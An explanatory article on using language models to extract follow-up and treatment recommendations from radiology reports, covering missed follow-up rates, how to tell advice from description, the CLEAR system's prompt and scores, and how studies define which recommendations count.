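# Extracting follow-up and treatment recommendations from radiology reports with language models

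## How radiology reports give advice and how that advice gets lost

A radiology report is a radiologist's written account of a medical scan, addressed to the clinician who ordered it (the referrer). Radiologists are doctors who specialise in reading X-rays, CT, MRI, ultrasound and similar images. Besides describing the images, they often recommend a next step, such as another scan in six months, a biopsy or a visit to a specialist. Most hospitals have no separate field for these recommendations, so they appear in ordinary prose, where a scheduling system cannot find them. For well over a decade, researchers have written software that extracts the recommendations from reports as structured entries, recording what to do, to which part of the body and by when. In recent years they have increasingly built this software on large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT.

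The referrer may be a family doctor, a surgeon or an emergency physician. Patients also read their reports, now that many hospitals give them direct access. McCoubrie (2026), a Bristol radiologist, notes in the review *The rules of actionable reporting* that patients tend to find reports too long and too technical. Most reports have two main parts. The findings record what the radiologist saw, normal and abnormal. The impression, which British radiologists usually call the conclusion, summarises the findings and gives the radiologist's judgement of what they mean.

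The position of a recommendation in the report matters because the conclusion is the only section a busy clinician is sure to read, in McCoubrie's words "particularly if the report is long". In *Analysis of Radiology Report Recommendation Characteristics and Rate of Recommended Action Performance*, White, Aronson and colleagues (2022) compared positions at a Boston hospital that gives radiologists a dedicated box for recommendations. Clinicians dealt with 88.6% of the recommendations inside the box and 63.6% of those elsewhere in the report, though only 32 fell outside the box.

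Here is a short made-up report on a patient who came to an emergency department with pain in the side.

> Examination: CT of the abdomen and pelvis.
>
> Reason for scan: Right flank pain. Kidney stone?
>
> Findings: 4 mm stone in the lower right ureter, with mild swelling of the right kidney. Liver, spleen, pancreas and bowel are normal. At the top edge of the scan, a 7 mm solid nodule in the lower lobe of the left lung.
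>
> Impression: 1. Small stone in the right ureter with mild obstruction. 2. Incidental 7 mm nodule in the left lung. Recommend CT of the chest in 6 months.

The scan confirmed that the patient has a stone. The nodule is an incidental finding, an abnormality on a scan ordered for another reason. The last sentence is a recommendation because it advises an action, while the rest of the report states facts. Since that action is another scan, radiologists call the sentence a recommendation for additional imaging (RAI), and "in 6 months" is its time frame. Most nodules of this size are harmless, but a few are early cancers. A later scan shows whether this one has grown.

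Lau, Payne and colleagues (2019) distinguish four purposes of advice in *Extraction and Analysis of Clinically Important Follow-up Recommendations in a Large Radiology Dataset*. A radiologist may want to follow up an unexpected sign of disease. The radiologist may also want to clarify a diagnosis or rule out a serious disease that the referrer already suspects, for instance by asking for an MRI when a CT leaves a spot in the liver unexplained. Surveillance advice asks for repeat scans to check that a known condition remains stable. Finally, the radiologist may tell the referrer which test will work best for the patient in future. Some advice is conditional, as in the paper's example of a radiologist who could not see a fetus's heart and spine properly. The radiologist recommends a repeat ultrasound in 4 to 5 weeks, then a specialised heart ultrasound if the heart is still hidden. Software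 that lists both scans without that condition makes the second scan look like a firm recommendation.

### Who has to act, and how often nobody does

The referrer is responsible for follow-up, and radiologists agree. In a survey of nearly 400 healthcare providers, about 250 of them radiologists, respondents put the referring or primary care clinician in charge of following up incidental findings (Health Imaging, *Radiologists, nonphysicians both say PCPs and referrers responsible for incidental findings follow-ups*). According to McCoubrie, radiologists now have an extra legal duty to make sure that urgent reports arrive, but a lung nodule that can wait six months is not urgent. Park, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) point out in *Identifying Imaging Follow-Up in Radiology Reports* that radiology departments usually do not track their own recommendations and may never learn whether anyone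 ordered the recommended scan.

A quarter to a half of recommendations for additional imaging are not carried out on time or at all, according to *New System of Care Improves Imaging Follow-Up and Reduces Diagnostic Errors*, a 2025 account from the Boston hospital group Mass General Brigham of research done there. *Interventions help reduce wasteful additional imaging recommendations*, an article about the same research on the trade site AuntMinnie, gives the range as a quarter to two-thirds.

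The share of recommendations not followed varies even more across single studies. White and colleagues found 12.6% of recommendations unresolved among primary care patients scanned in 2018. Park and colleagues found no follow-up scan for 28.7% of 586 CT and MRI reports from 2007 to 2020. At a hospital in Jeddah in 2017, clinicians did not carry out 53% of 523 recommendations, according to Alsharif, Alasaad and colleagues (2022) in *Assessment of the Response to Abdominal and Pelvic Computed Tomography Report Recommendations*. In Iowa, 33 of 54 patients (61%) whose chest CT reports from 2022 to 2024 advised dedicated breast imaging never had it, according to Hui, Policeni and colleagues (2026) in *Incidental Breast Findings on Chest CT*. *Lung-Reporting and Data System Category (Lung-RADS) and Adherence to Low-Dose Computed Tomography* (2026) reports the highest rate, from lung cancer screening: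 71.5% of 4,518 people whose scans between 2016 and 2021 called for more than the routine yearly check did not get the recommended follow-up.

Some of this spread reflects real differences between hospitals and patients, but a good deal of it reflects how thoroughly the researchers searched for follow-up. White and colleagues first searched only coded data, such as test results and appointments, and 183 of 593 recommendations (31%) appeared not to have been carried out. When they read the full medical records, they found that 108 of the 183 had been resolved. Park and colleagues searched the records of a single health system, so a scan done elsewhere would count as missing. Denominators can also mislead. *Clinical Relevance and Follow-Up of Incidental CT Imaging Findings for COVID-19 Diagnosis* (Marty, Kerber and colleagues, 2025) reports that Zurich clinicians ignored advice in 45 of 94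 cases (47.9%), but the radiologist had recommended nothing further for 25 of those 94 findings.

### Lost or declined

Clinicians sometimes have good reason not to order a recommended scan. The radiologist often knows little about the patient beyond a line on the request form. The patient may have had the scan elsewhere last month, or may be too ill to benefit from it. Of the 108 recommendations that White and colleagues reclassified as settled, clinicians had judged the action unwarranted in 45 and had done something else instead in 28. *Predictors of Physician Agreement With Radiologist-Recommended Follow-up Imaging* (Flash, Lynch and colleagues, 2024) covers a larger sample, in which referrers recorded whether they agreed with 9,406 recommendations between 2019 and 2022. They agreed with 88.6%. The most common reason for refusing, given in 44.5% of refusals, was that the advice was not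 clinically relevant.

In a study from the same Boston hospital, DOTmed reports, referrers agreed with 4,881 of 5,856 recommendations, and patients completed 3,651 of those scans. About 62% of recommendations therefore led to a completed scan, 17% lacked the referrer's agreement, and 21% had the referrer's agreement but the scan was not done. This last group is the clearest case of lost advice, and most of its patients lived in low-income areas.

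In other cases it is harder to tell whether a recommendation was skipped on purpose or overlooked, because clinicians seldom write down why they did nothing. Alsharif and colleagues found no recorded reason for 199 of the 278 recommendations that were not carried out. Patient outcomes can help partly with this question. In *Pulmonary nodules in Denmark*, a national study from 2025, more than 30% of patients with a lung nodule had no follow-up chest CT within a year. Among those who were alive and free of cancer at that point, the later risk of lung cancer was below one percentage point, which suggests that doctors were mostly skipping scans for low-risk patients.

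*Resource Utilization and Timeliness of Care* (Zhou, Habib and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of 23,789 American patients with nodules of 9 mm or more between 2006 and 2016, 36.7% had no documented follow-up imaging. Among those found to have lung cancer, 92.9% did have it. This higher rate is less reassuring than it looks because the comparison is partly circular. Doctors seldom diagnose lung cancer without further imaging, and a cancer that nobody looked for within the study's 27 months would count as no cancer.

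### Where the advice goes missing

The case of the patient with the kidney stone shows how easily follow-up advice gets lost. The emergency doctor reads the first line of the impression, treats the stone and sends the patient home. Six months later that doctor is no longer in contact with the patient, and the family doctor may never have seen the report. Park and colleagues list the usual causes: the referrer overlooks the advice or loses track of it while dealing with a more acute illness, the advice is lost when one team hands over to another, nobody tells the patient, or the patient does not book or attend the appointment. A high volume of test results makes all of these more likely. In an older survey that Lau and colleagues cite, 262 physicians spent an average of 74 minutes of each clinical day on test results, and 83% reported reviewing at least one result late in the previous two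 months.

Handovers lower the completion rate for recommended scans. *Factors Affecting Adherence to Recommendations for Additional Imaging of Incidental Findings* (2020) found that only 39.1% of the scans recommended for incidental findings at one Massachusetts centre took place. Even among patients who had a primary care doctor at the same institution, the rate fell from 66.7% for outpatients to 46.0% for emergency patients and 36.0% for inpatients, whose care involves the most handovers.

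Recommendations are often lost after the report has been read. Of the 75 that remained unresolved in White and colleagues' study, 43 had an agreed plan that nobody ordered or scheduled, 26 had no agreed plan, and in 6 the patient cancelled or did not appear. A program that extracts recommendations from reports can alert doctors to ones they overlooked, but it can do little about agreed plans that are never scheduled unless somebody also uses its output to check, months later, whether the scan took place. The Mass General Brigham hospital with such tracking completed or scheduled 84.7% of clearly actionable recommendations, against 59.6% at a comparison hospital.

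Wording also plays a part. McCoubrie relays evidence-based advice that referrers act more often on recommendations in absolute terms, but that radiologists should still soften most of their guidance with phrases like "may consider" so that the referrer has room to disagree. In a study by Hui and colleagues, patients had the breast imaging after 18 of 34 direct recommendations and after none of the 20 that made it optional. The numbers are small, radiologists probably use firmer words for more worrying findings, and Hui and colleagues cite another study that found no difference.

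### Radiologists disagree about when to advise

Whether a report contains advice depends heavily on who wrote it. RSNA's *Radiologists Vary in Follow-Up Imaging Recommendations* describes an analysis of 318,366 reports from one Boston hospital in 2016. Radiologists within the same subspecialty differed in how readily they recommended follow-up by a factor of 2.8 to 6.7, depending on the subspecialty. Later papers quote the upper figure as a "nearly sevenfold" difference. Years of experience did not explain these differences. The researchers suggested fear of lawsuits, different tolerance for risk and uneven knowledge of guidelines as causes, and their lead author, Laila Cochon, said that nobody knows what the right amount of follow-up advice is.

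A later study of head and neck scans from 2021 and 2022 found an even wider gap. The share of reports recommending more imaging ranged from 0.8% to 22.0% across the 61 radiologists, a 27.5-fold difference, according to Applied Radiology's *Varying Radiologist Decisions Contribute to Additional Head and Neck Imaging*. One unusual radiologist can change that ratio a lot, so the study's other result is more informative. About three-quarters of the variation that the statistical model could explain was due to the individual radiologist, and only a quarter to measurable features of the patient, the scan or the doctor.

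These problems carry over to extraction software. If a radiologist saw the 7 mm nodule and advised nothing, the software should extract no recommendation, even if a guideline strongly favours a repeat scan.

### Language models, prompts and scores

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict how a passage continues. Large ones, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 (both from 2024 and old by now), can follow written instructions, so nobody has to program a rule for each phrase a radiologist might use. The prompt is everything the user gives the model, which here means the instructions and the report.

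The wording of a prompt determines whether a model extracts the radiologist's recommendation or makes its own. Kaya, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o for Automated Determination of Follow-up Examinations Based on Radiology Reports*, told GPT-4o to "specify the exact timeframe and imaging modality recommended for follow-up evaluation". They wanted the model to decide the proper follow-up itself, and senior radiologists graded its answers against medical guidelines. A reader could just as well take the instruction as a request to extract what the radiologist had recommended, and a good answer to one request may be a wrong answer to the other.

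Researchers score extraction by comparing the software's output with labels that people have put on the same reports. Suppose that 20 of 100 reports contain a recommendation, and that the software flags 25 reports, 18 of them correctly. It has missed 2 recommendations and invented 7. Precision is the share of flagged items that are right, 18 out of 25, or 0.72. Recall is the share of right items that the software flagged, 18 out of 20, or 0.90. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

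F1 = 2 × (0.72 × 0.90) / (0.72 + 0.90) = 0.80

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. Software with perfect precision and a recall of 0.10 would have an ordinary average of 0.55 but an F1 of 0.18. Accuracy is a poor measure here because most reports contain no advice. The software in the example is right about 91 reports, but a program that never flagged anything would be right about 80.

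People make mistakes when they label reports, so researchers also measure inter-annotator agreement, which is how often people who label the same reports independently give the same label. They can use F1 for this too, treating one person's labels as correct. In a first set of 800 reports, Lau and colleagues had a radiologist and an internal medicine specialist mark every sentence that gave a recommendation. Out of 18,748 sentences, the radiologist marked 118 and the internist marked 114. Both marked 113 of the same sentences, for an F1 of 0.974.

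Agreement that high is not typical. On 50 reports from a second collection, where two reviewers corrected the output of an earlier program, first-round agreement was only 0.59. The reviewers had added entirely different sentences, and when they met, each accepted most of the other's additions. They had mostly been overlooking advice, as referrers do, and the researchers tightened the labelling rules. On the related task of matching a recommendation to the later scan that fulfilled it, two medical students in the study by Park and colleagues reached 0.846. Once software agrees with human labels about as well as people agree with each other, researchers can no longer use the test to distinguish the software's errors from the labellers'.

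## Telling a recommended action from a description of a condition

Radiologists often put advice and observations side by side, so extraction software needs an exact rule for telling them apart. A recommendation names an action and advises someone to take it, while a description states what is present, how severe it is or how it has changed.

A statement usually recommends an action if it involves something someone would have to do and the radiologist advises doing it. In the report on the patient with the kidney stone, the chest CT is a recommended action because the radiologist advises someone to order it, while the size of the lung nodule only describes a condition.

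Single words don't reliably distinguish a recommendation from a description. "Follow-up" can refer to a future scan or a past one, and some advice contains no word for advising. Software built by Lau and colleagues identified "Dedicated MRI of this region would be helpful for further evaluation" as a recommendation. The sentence is worded as a remark about MRI, but its purpose is to get the referrer to order one. Radiologists have a reason to word advice indirectly. McCoubrie cites a survey in which 18 doctors who refer patients for PET-CT, a scan that combines CT with a radioactive tracer, were least happy with advice in mandatory wording and with advice on specific management.

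The test applies to each statement, and one sentence may contain several. White and colleagues divided each recommendation into an action, a time frame and any contingency, meaning a condition or qualification. In their example, a patient who smokes should have a repeat CT in a year. The repeat CT is the action, and smoking is a fact about the patient that determines whether the advice applies. Of their 598 recommendations, 147 (24.6%) had a contingency.

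### Six hard statements

| Statement | What would someone have to do? | Does the radiologist advise it? | Recommendation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Follow-up CT scheduled in 3 months" | Attend an existing appointment | No, this records a booking | No |
| "Stable on follow-up" | Nothing | No | No |
| "Chest tube in place" | Nothing new | No, the treatment is under way | No |
| "Concerning for malignancy" | The statement names no action | No | No |
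| "Clinical correlation recommended" | Compare the scan with the patient's symptoms and examination | Yes | Yes, but too vague to track |
| "No further imaging needed" | Nothing | The radiologist advises against another scan | No, but worth recording |

The scheduled CT is the hardest case to classify. A clinician may order a second scan if software presents it as new advice, but if software ignores it and the appointment falls through, the missed scan may go unnoticed. Software should record it as a plan and check it against the appointment system. Lau and colleagues' software did not separate plans from recommendations. Its recommendations included "Patient will follow-up in four weeks for further evaluation", which reads as a plan, although the researchers had defined a recommendation as a statement advising the referring clinician to investigate a finding further.

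A program that searches for keywords can mistake "stable on follow-up" for a recommendation. Here "follow-up" means the scan that the radiologist is describing, and "stable" means the finding has not changed. The program can also confuse "chest tube in place", which describes a treatment the patient already has, with "recommend chest tube", because both phrases name the tube used to drain air or fluid from around the lung.

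"Concerning for malignancy" can also lead a model to make an error. Any doctor can guess what should come next, perhaps a biopsy or a visit to a cancer specialist, and a language model has learned much of the same information. If the model returns "biopsy" when the report doesn't recommend one, it has invented a recommendation. The radiologist may have left the step out because the patient already has a cancer diagnosis, or because the referrer is better placed to choose.

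Hospitals may still want to know about alarming findings that come without a recommendation, but detecting them is a separate task. *Open LLM-based actionable incidental finding extraction* (2025) describes a system that does this. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, on 1,999 PET-CT reports of patients with lung cancer, in which a physician had marked the incidental findings that might call for action. On new reports from the same source, the model reached an F1 of 0.917 at deciding whether a report contained such a finding and 0.754 at identifying the right sentences. On 460 outside reports, the scores fell to 0.79 and 0.522. Flagging a report seems to be easier than identifying the relevant sentences, and a system that separates actions from descriptions has to identify the sentences.

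"Clinical correlation recommended" counts as a recommendation because the radiologist advises something, but nobody can book it and no record would show whether it had happened. Park and colleagues left out reports whose only advice was of this kind or was "attention on follow-up is recommended", where the radiologist asks whoever reads the next scan to look at a particular spot but does not request a scan. These exclusions helped to cut their sample from 720 reports to 586. Before anyone labels a report, the designers have to decide whether the system should capture such advice.

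A statement that no further imaging is needed gives advice but recommends no action. White and colleagues found 7 such statements among 532 reports with an entry in the recommendations box. Software that treated every entry as a recommendation would have recorded seven false ones. People make this mistake too. Of the 593 recommendations that the researchers went on to track, a fuller reading showed that in 4 cases the radiologist had recommended no follow-up. These statements are still worth storing separately because they may cancel advice in an earlier report, whereas a report that doesn't mention follow-up leaves that advice in place.

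### How CLEAR draws the line

The most explicit published attempt to make a language model apply this distinction comes from *CLEAR* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a system developed at the University of Chicago with partners in the United States and China. CLEAR was built to check chest X-ray reports written by computer programs against reports by radiologists. It turns each report into a table and then compares the tables.

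CLEAR first labels 13 conditions in each report as positive, negative or unclear. The conditions include pneumonia, fluid around the lung, fractures and "support devices", which covers items such as tubes and lines. For each positive condition, CLEAR then sends the report to the model five more times, with a different prompt each time. Four prompts ask for a description of the condition, covering whether it is new, whether it is getting better or worse, how severe it is and where it is. The fifth asks for the recommendation. Recommendations therefore have their own column in the table, and the designers had to tell the model what may go into it.

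In the recommendation prompt, the model takes the role of a radiologist reviewing a report in which a condition is already marked positive. The model must list the treatments or follow-ups associated with that condition, using only phrases that describe specific ones the report recommends. It may not include phrases that merely describe the condition. It must list each treatment or follow-up as a separate entry and return "N/A" if the report mentions none.

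The ban on mere description excludes "stable on follow-up" and "concerning for malignancy", but it helps much less with statements that report an action. The prompt defines its target with three different verbs: treatments *associated* with the condition, treatments *recommended* for it, and "N/A" if no action is *mentioned*. A chest tube is associated with a collapsed lung and mentioned in the report, but not recommended. A model will leave the tube out if it gives most weight to "recommended" and include it if it gives most weight to "associated".

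One of the prompt's two sample answers is "follow-up CT scheduled in 3 months", the booking that fails the test above. A model that follows this example would return bookings as recommendations. This does little harm in CLEAR, because the same prompt runs on both reports and a shared mistake partly cancels out. In software that lists what clinicians should order, the same mistake would produce duplicate requests.

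*RadMatch* (2026), another system for comparing radiology reports, instead uses a prompt that asks a model for every finding in a report and forbids management recommendations. Each finding must include details such as its side of the body, its measurements and any comparison with an earlier scan, so "stable on follow-up" would count as part of a finding. The model must also keep uncertain findings, such as a lesion "too small to characterize", and never create a finding that the report does not state.

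Nobody appears to have run the two prompts on the same reports, but this would be an easy check. Statements that both prompts captured, or that neither did, would be good candidates for human review.

### How well two models followed the rule

Jiang and colleagues tested CLEAR on 100 chest X-ray reports, chosen at random from the abnormal reports in MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection. Three radiologists labelled the 13 conditions in each report. For each condition they judged present, the researchers ran the five attribute prompts on GPT-4o (November 2024 version) and Llama-3.1-8B (2024). Radiologists rated every answer as incorrect (0), partly correct (0.5) or correct (1). The averages were as follows.

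| What the prompt asked for | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the condition is new | 0.777 | 0.662 |
| Change | 0.855 | 0.663 |
| Severity | 0.777 | 0.570 |
| Location | 0.867 | 0.757 |
| Recommendation | 0.936 | 0.404 |

Recommendations were GPT-4o's highest-scoring category and Llama's lowest. The researchers attribute GPT-4o's score to the formulaic language of radiologists' advice, and Llama's to unrelated descriptive phrases, such as "signs of generalized fluid overload", that it returned as recommendations. That phrase means the body is holding too much fluid. A doctor might well prescribe a drug in response, but the phrase doesn't name or recommend a treatment, so the prompt forbids returning it.

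Both scores could also reflect how few reports contain advice. Like accuracy, they favor a model that readily answers "N/A" in that case, because the answer is usually right. The paper does not give the share of "N/A" answers, but it was probably high. In a set of 3.3 million reports, software by Lau and colleagues found recommendations in only 7.7% of X-ray reports and 6.0% of reports on X-rays from portable machines. The share with advice should be larger in the CLEAR sample, which has no normal reports, but it would have to be many times larger to make "N/A" a rare answer.

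The paper's other scores support this. Jiang and colleagues also used automatic measures to compare the models' answers with the radiologists' final versions. BLEU-4 measures only shared runs of words, while another measure uses OpenAI's o1-mini model to judge how close the meanings are. For locations, GPT-4o scored 0.785 on meaning but only 0.500 on wording, as one would expect when two people describe the same place in different words. For recommendations, it scored 0.888 on meaning and 0.885 on wording. Free text seldom matches that closely, so these scores strongly suggest that many of the recommendation answers were "N/A" in both versions, although answers copied word for word from the report could have the same effect.

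If "N/A" were the right answer 90% of the time, to use a made-up figure, a program that always returned "N/A" would score 0.90, ignoring half marks. That is close to GPT-4o's 0.936 and more than twice Llama's score. GPT-4o could then have reached 0.936 by never inventing advice but finding only 36% of the real recommendations, or by finding all of them but inventing advice for 7% of the conditions that had none. These two systems would be very different for a hospital, but they would get the same score.

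On the same assumption, Llama must have invented advice for between 55% and 66% of the conditions that had none. Its low score is therefore good evidence that it broke the rule against descriptions, whereas GPT-4o's high score is weaker evidence that it can find advice. Jiang and colleagues say they have released the radiologists' answers on PhysioNet, a repository of medical data, so anyone with access could count the "N/A" answers and score the two situations separately.

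The way the researchers made the answer key may also have hidden some missed recommendations. The radiologists checked and corrected what the two models had returned instead of extracting the recommendations themselves. An invented recommendation is easy to spot in this kind of review because the odd phrase is on the screen, but to catch a wrong "N/A", the reviewer has to reread the report and notice what is missing. In the study by Lau and colleagues, reviewers who corrected a program's output in a similar way overlooked many recommendations.

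The small model's failure may be fixable. For CLEAR's labelling step, the researchers also trained Llama-3.1-8B on 550 reports with carefully checked labels. Its F1 rose from 0.714 to 0.949 for conditions that the report ruled out, but barely changed for conditions that were present (0.910 to 0.905). So the model could learn to recognise when something was absent. For the recommendation step, the researchers gave it only a prompt, without training, and both sample answers in that prompt contain a follow-up. A sample answer of "N/A" might have helped.

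Newer small models probably do better, though the CLEAR paper has no results for any model released after 2024. The nearest evidence is from Park and colleagues, who had models match recommendations to later scans. GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model OpenAI released in 2025, reached an F1 of 0.828, compared with 0.832 for GPT-4o. That task starts with a known recommendation, so it does not show whether the model would mistake a description for a recommendation.

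### Which condition the advice belongs to

CLEAR extracts advice one condition at a time, but a single piece of advice often applies to several conditions. In the paper's example, a computer-written report ends with "Repeat chest X-ray in 24 hours to monitor pneumothorax and opacities". A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, and opacities are pale patches on the X-ray. The report also mentions atelectasis, or partly collapsed lung tissue.

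CLEAR returns the repeat X-ray twice, once for the opacities and once for the atelectasis, although the sentence does not mention atelectasis. It does not score the advice under pneumothorax, which is in the sentence, because the radiologist reported no pneumothorax and CLEAR compares advice only for conditions that the computer-written report has identified correctly.

Linking the scan to the atelectasis is defensible. "Opacity" describes how something looks, and atelectasis is one explanation for that look, so both words may refer to the same patch of lung. It is unclear from the sentence alone whether the advice covers one problem or two. Two competent readers could link the scan differently, and a strict comparison would mark one of them wrong.

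The patient needs one X-ray, but a hospital program that copied CLEAR's table into a task list would list two. Merging identical actions solves this, provided that the merged entry keeps every condition the X-ray is meant to check. Otherwise, a clinician who sees that the opacities have cleared might cancel an X-ray that is still needed for the pneumothorax.

The sentence that recommends an action often doesn't mention a condition. Lau and colleagues found a stated reason in only about 51% of the recommendation sentences their software extracted. Readers usually find the reason in the sentence before, so for their best method, Park and colleagues replaced the full report with the recommendation sentence, the sentence before it, and basic details such as the type of scan. With this input, GPT-4o's F1 rose from 0.772 to 0.832, mostly because it accepted fewer wrong scans.

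In one case, a radiologist noted dark spots in the spleen and suggested a CT of the abdomen and pelvis. Given the whole report, GPT-4o accepted a later chest X-ray as the follow-up because both reports also mentioned pneumonia. It answered correctly when given only the two sentences about the spleen. Using only the sentences about a finding would fail, however, if a radiologist listed several findings and put a single recommendation after the last of them.

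Recommendations that covered several findings also made it harder to decide whether a later scan had fulfilled them. GPT-OSS-20B tended to reject any scan that did not address all the findings, so Park and colleagues had to add an instruction that a scan addressing some of them still counts.

A more serious problem with starting from conditions is that some recommendations are missed. CLEAR extracts recommendations only for positive conditions, but radiologists often recommend a scan because they are unsure. If a radiologist is unsure whether a patient has pneumonia and recommends a CT to find out, pneumonia may be labeled "unclear", and CLEAR then does not extract the recommendation for it. CLEAR also misses recommendations about anything outside its 13 conditions.

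The score of 0.936 doesn't reflect these losses, because the researchers gave the models the radiologists' own list of positive conditions. In ordinary use, the model would have to make that list itself, and it would also miss the advice for any condition it left out. GPT-4o's F1 for identifying positive conditions was 0.934 over all labels together, but only 0.805 when each of the 13 conditions counted equally, so it did worse on some of the rarer ones.

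Lau and colleagues' software worked in the opposite order, first finding sentences that gave advice and then searching them for the reason. When it found no reason, the recommendation stayed on the list, and a person could still work out its purpose.

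## Which recommendations count: imaging, tests, treatment and unstated advice

An accuracy figure for extraction software is hard to interpret without knowing which recommendations the software must capture and which it must leave out. In *Automatic Fully-Contextualized Recommendation Extraction from Radiology Reports*, Steinkamp, Chambers and colleagues (2021) used a very broad definition, counting any words indicating that the ordering clinician should, or should not, do or consider something. In a random sample of 2,272 reports from the University of Pennsylvania's hospitals, they marked 1,820 recommendations, 1,283 of which advised another scan.

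A program that found all 1,283 imaging recommendations and nothing else would have an F1 of 1.00 if only imaging advice counted, but a recall of 0.70 and an F1 of 0.83 if every kind of advice did.

### Kinds of advice

The Pennsylvania sample covers all types of patients, including inpatients, while White and colleagues' 598 recommendations were all for patients of one primary care practice. The two counts show how much the mix of advice depends on who the patients are.

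| Advised action | Pennsylvania, all patients (1,820) | Boston, primary care (598) |
|---|---|---|
| Another scan | 1,283 (70.5%) | 461 (77.1%) |
| Compare with the patient's history or examination | 205 (11.3%) | No such category |
| Biopsy, colonoscopy or other procedure | 106 (5.8%) | 47 (7.9%) |
| Too vague to name an action | 100 (5.5%) | No such category |
| Compare with older images | 49 (2.7%) | 9 (1.5%) |
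| Laboratory test | 31 (1.7%) | No such category |
| Treatment | 28 (1.5%) | 1 (0.2%) |
| Referral to a specialist | 18 (1.0%) | 119 (19.9%) |
| Check for a named diagnosis | No such category | 13 (2.2%) |

The Boston shares add up to more than 100% because 55 recommendations offered a choice between two kinds of action.

Every scope includes further imaging. Imaging makes up most of the advice, and software can check whether a recommended scan was done by looking for its report. Imaging advice also most needs tracking, since White and colleagues found that clinicians had settled 85.2% of imaging recommendations, against 92.9% of the others. An imaging-only scope works poorly when the advice offers an alternative to a scan, such as a pelvic ultrasound or a visit to a gynaecologist. If the patient sees the gynaecologist, a program that watches only for scans will list the ultrasound as overdue.

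Recommendations for laboratory tests are rare, and 20 of the 31 in the Pennsylvania sample came from ultrasound reports. Lau and colleagues' definition includes them because it covers further evaluation "by either other tests or further imaging". In *Use of Machine Learning to Identify Follow-Up Recommendations in Radiology Reports*, Carrodeguas, Lacson and colleagues counted only explicit suggestions of further imaging or of a procedure such as a biopsy, colonoscopy or cystoscopy (a camera inspection of the bladder), which excludes laboratory tests and referrals.

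A program that left out referrals would miss about 1% of the advice in the Pennsylvania sample and a fifth of it in White and colleagues' practice. The shares probably differ because family doctors have to send patients elsewhere for specialist care, while hospital patients often have specialists at hand. A scope chosen for one clinic may therefore not suit another.

Treatment recommendations have the least evidence behind them. Steinkamp and colleagues give "incision and drainage" and "diuresis" (using drugs to clear excess fluid) as examples. Their data contain only 28 treatment recommendations, in at most 1.2% of reports. They held back a tenth of the data for testing, so the test set would contain about three. A good overall score on such a test is almost no evidence that the software can find advice to insert a drain or start a drug.

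Neither study counted advice to move a misplaced tube separately. Such advice should be most common in intensive care, where staff take chest X-rays partly to check the position of tubes and lines, which primary care patients seldom have. Jiang and colleagues did include treatment in CLEAR, whose prompt covers "treatment(s)/follow-up(s)" together. This suits a tool that checks whether one report contains everything another does, but advice about tubes is of little use in a tool that reminds clinics about scans due in six months.

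The same goes for same-day advice. The CLEAR paper includes a further prompt that sorts advice into immediate, short-term and long-term, though Jiang and colleagues report no scores for it. The prompt's example of immediate advice is "Urgent chest tube placement recommended". A tracking system that flags overdue recommendations would catch this far too late. Park and colleagues removed reports whose recommendation called for, or led to, same-day investigation of an acute problem. Radiologists can telephone about urgent matters, which is a better channel. White and colleagues found that clinicians settled 93.6% of recommendations when the record showed direct contact between radiologist and referrer, and 84.8% when it did not.

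Routine screening affects the totals much more than treatment does. The most common recommendation in the Pennsylvania sample was "screening mammogram", with 89 mentions, and "normal interval follow-up" had another 55. Together they make up 8% of everything Steinkamp and colleagues marked. White and colleagues left mammograms out because their hospital already tracked abnormal ones through a separate system. Including routine screening will raise the count of recommendations and probably the score, since stock phrases are easy to find.

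Almost all studies count conditional recommendations. White and colleagues sorted the conditions by how much judgement they required. In 79 recommendations, someone could check the condition in the record or by asking the patient, for instance whether the patient smokes. Another 31 required a clinical decision from the referrer, and 66 had only loose qualifiers such as "consider" or "elective". Some recommendations had more than one condition. In 25 cases the condition turned out to rule the action out, so a program that ignored conditions would have pursued follow-up those patients didn't need.

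Advice against follow-up is the easiest kind to misread as its opposite. Steinkamp and colleagues treat "No further follow-up is required" as a recommendation, mark "follow-up" as its action, and record in a separate field that the radiologist negated it. Their sample contains 108 negated recommendations, or 6% of the total. A scheduling system that ignored that field would treat all 108 as requests for follow-up.

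### The definitions side by side

The published share of reports that contain a recommendation ranges from about 5% to about 20%. The 5% figure comes from Northwestern Medicine, a Chicago health system with 11 hospitals, and covers only lung findings. The next table shows what each figure includes. The last row is for a system that instead looks for findings that need action, whether or not the radiologist recommended any.

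| Dataset or programme | What counts | What it leaves out | Share of reports that qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinkamp and colleagues, Pennsylvania | Anything the referrer should or should not do or consider | No type of advice | Not given; 80 recommendations per 100 reports, repeats included |
| Lau and colleagues, Seattle, 2008–2018 | Advice to evaluate a finding further by imaging or other tests | Treatment | "About 15%" by their own estimate; 19.9% on average as Park and colleagues quote them |
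| Carrodeguas and colleagues, Boston, 2016 | Explicit suggestion of more imaging or a procedure | Clinical correlation, laboratory tests, referrals, drugs | 12.7% of 1,000 |
| White and colleagues, Boston, 2018 | Any action entered in the recommendations box, for primary care patients | Mammograms; reports with an empty box | 10.8% of 4,911 |
| Park and colleagues, Seattle, 2007–2020 | Follow-up imaging of a new mass in one of six organs, after CT or MRI | Vague advice; same-day advice | 12.8% of CT and 9.8% of MRI reports, before those exclusions |
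| Northwestern Medicine, Chicago | Follow-up of lung findings | All other organs | About 5% |
| Jiang and colleagues (CLEAR) | Treatment and follow-up for 13 chest conditions | Advice on conditions that are unclear or not listed | Not given |
| *Open LLM-based actionable incidental finding extraction*, London | Incidental findings that need action, with or without written advice | The lung cancer under investigation; minor findings | 39% of 1,999 at one site, 62% of 460 at another |

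Part of this spread comes from the definitions. Northwestern's figure is low because it counts only lung recommendations. Steinkamp and colleagues' count is high partly because it includes 205 recommendations that ask only for clinical correlation, which Carrodeguas and colleagues exclude. It also counts each mention separately, and radiologists often repeat a recommendation in the findings and the impression.

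The gap between 12.7% in Boston and 19.9% in Seattle is harder to explain. The mix of scan types does not appear to explain it. In Boston, Carrodeguas and colleagues found recommendations in 25.3% of CT reports, 18.8% of MRI reports, 8.5% of ultrasound reports and 6.3% of X-ray reports. Applying those rates to Seattle's mix of the same four types gives an overall share of 12.0%, slightly lower than Boston's.

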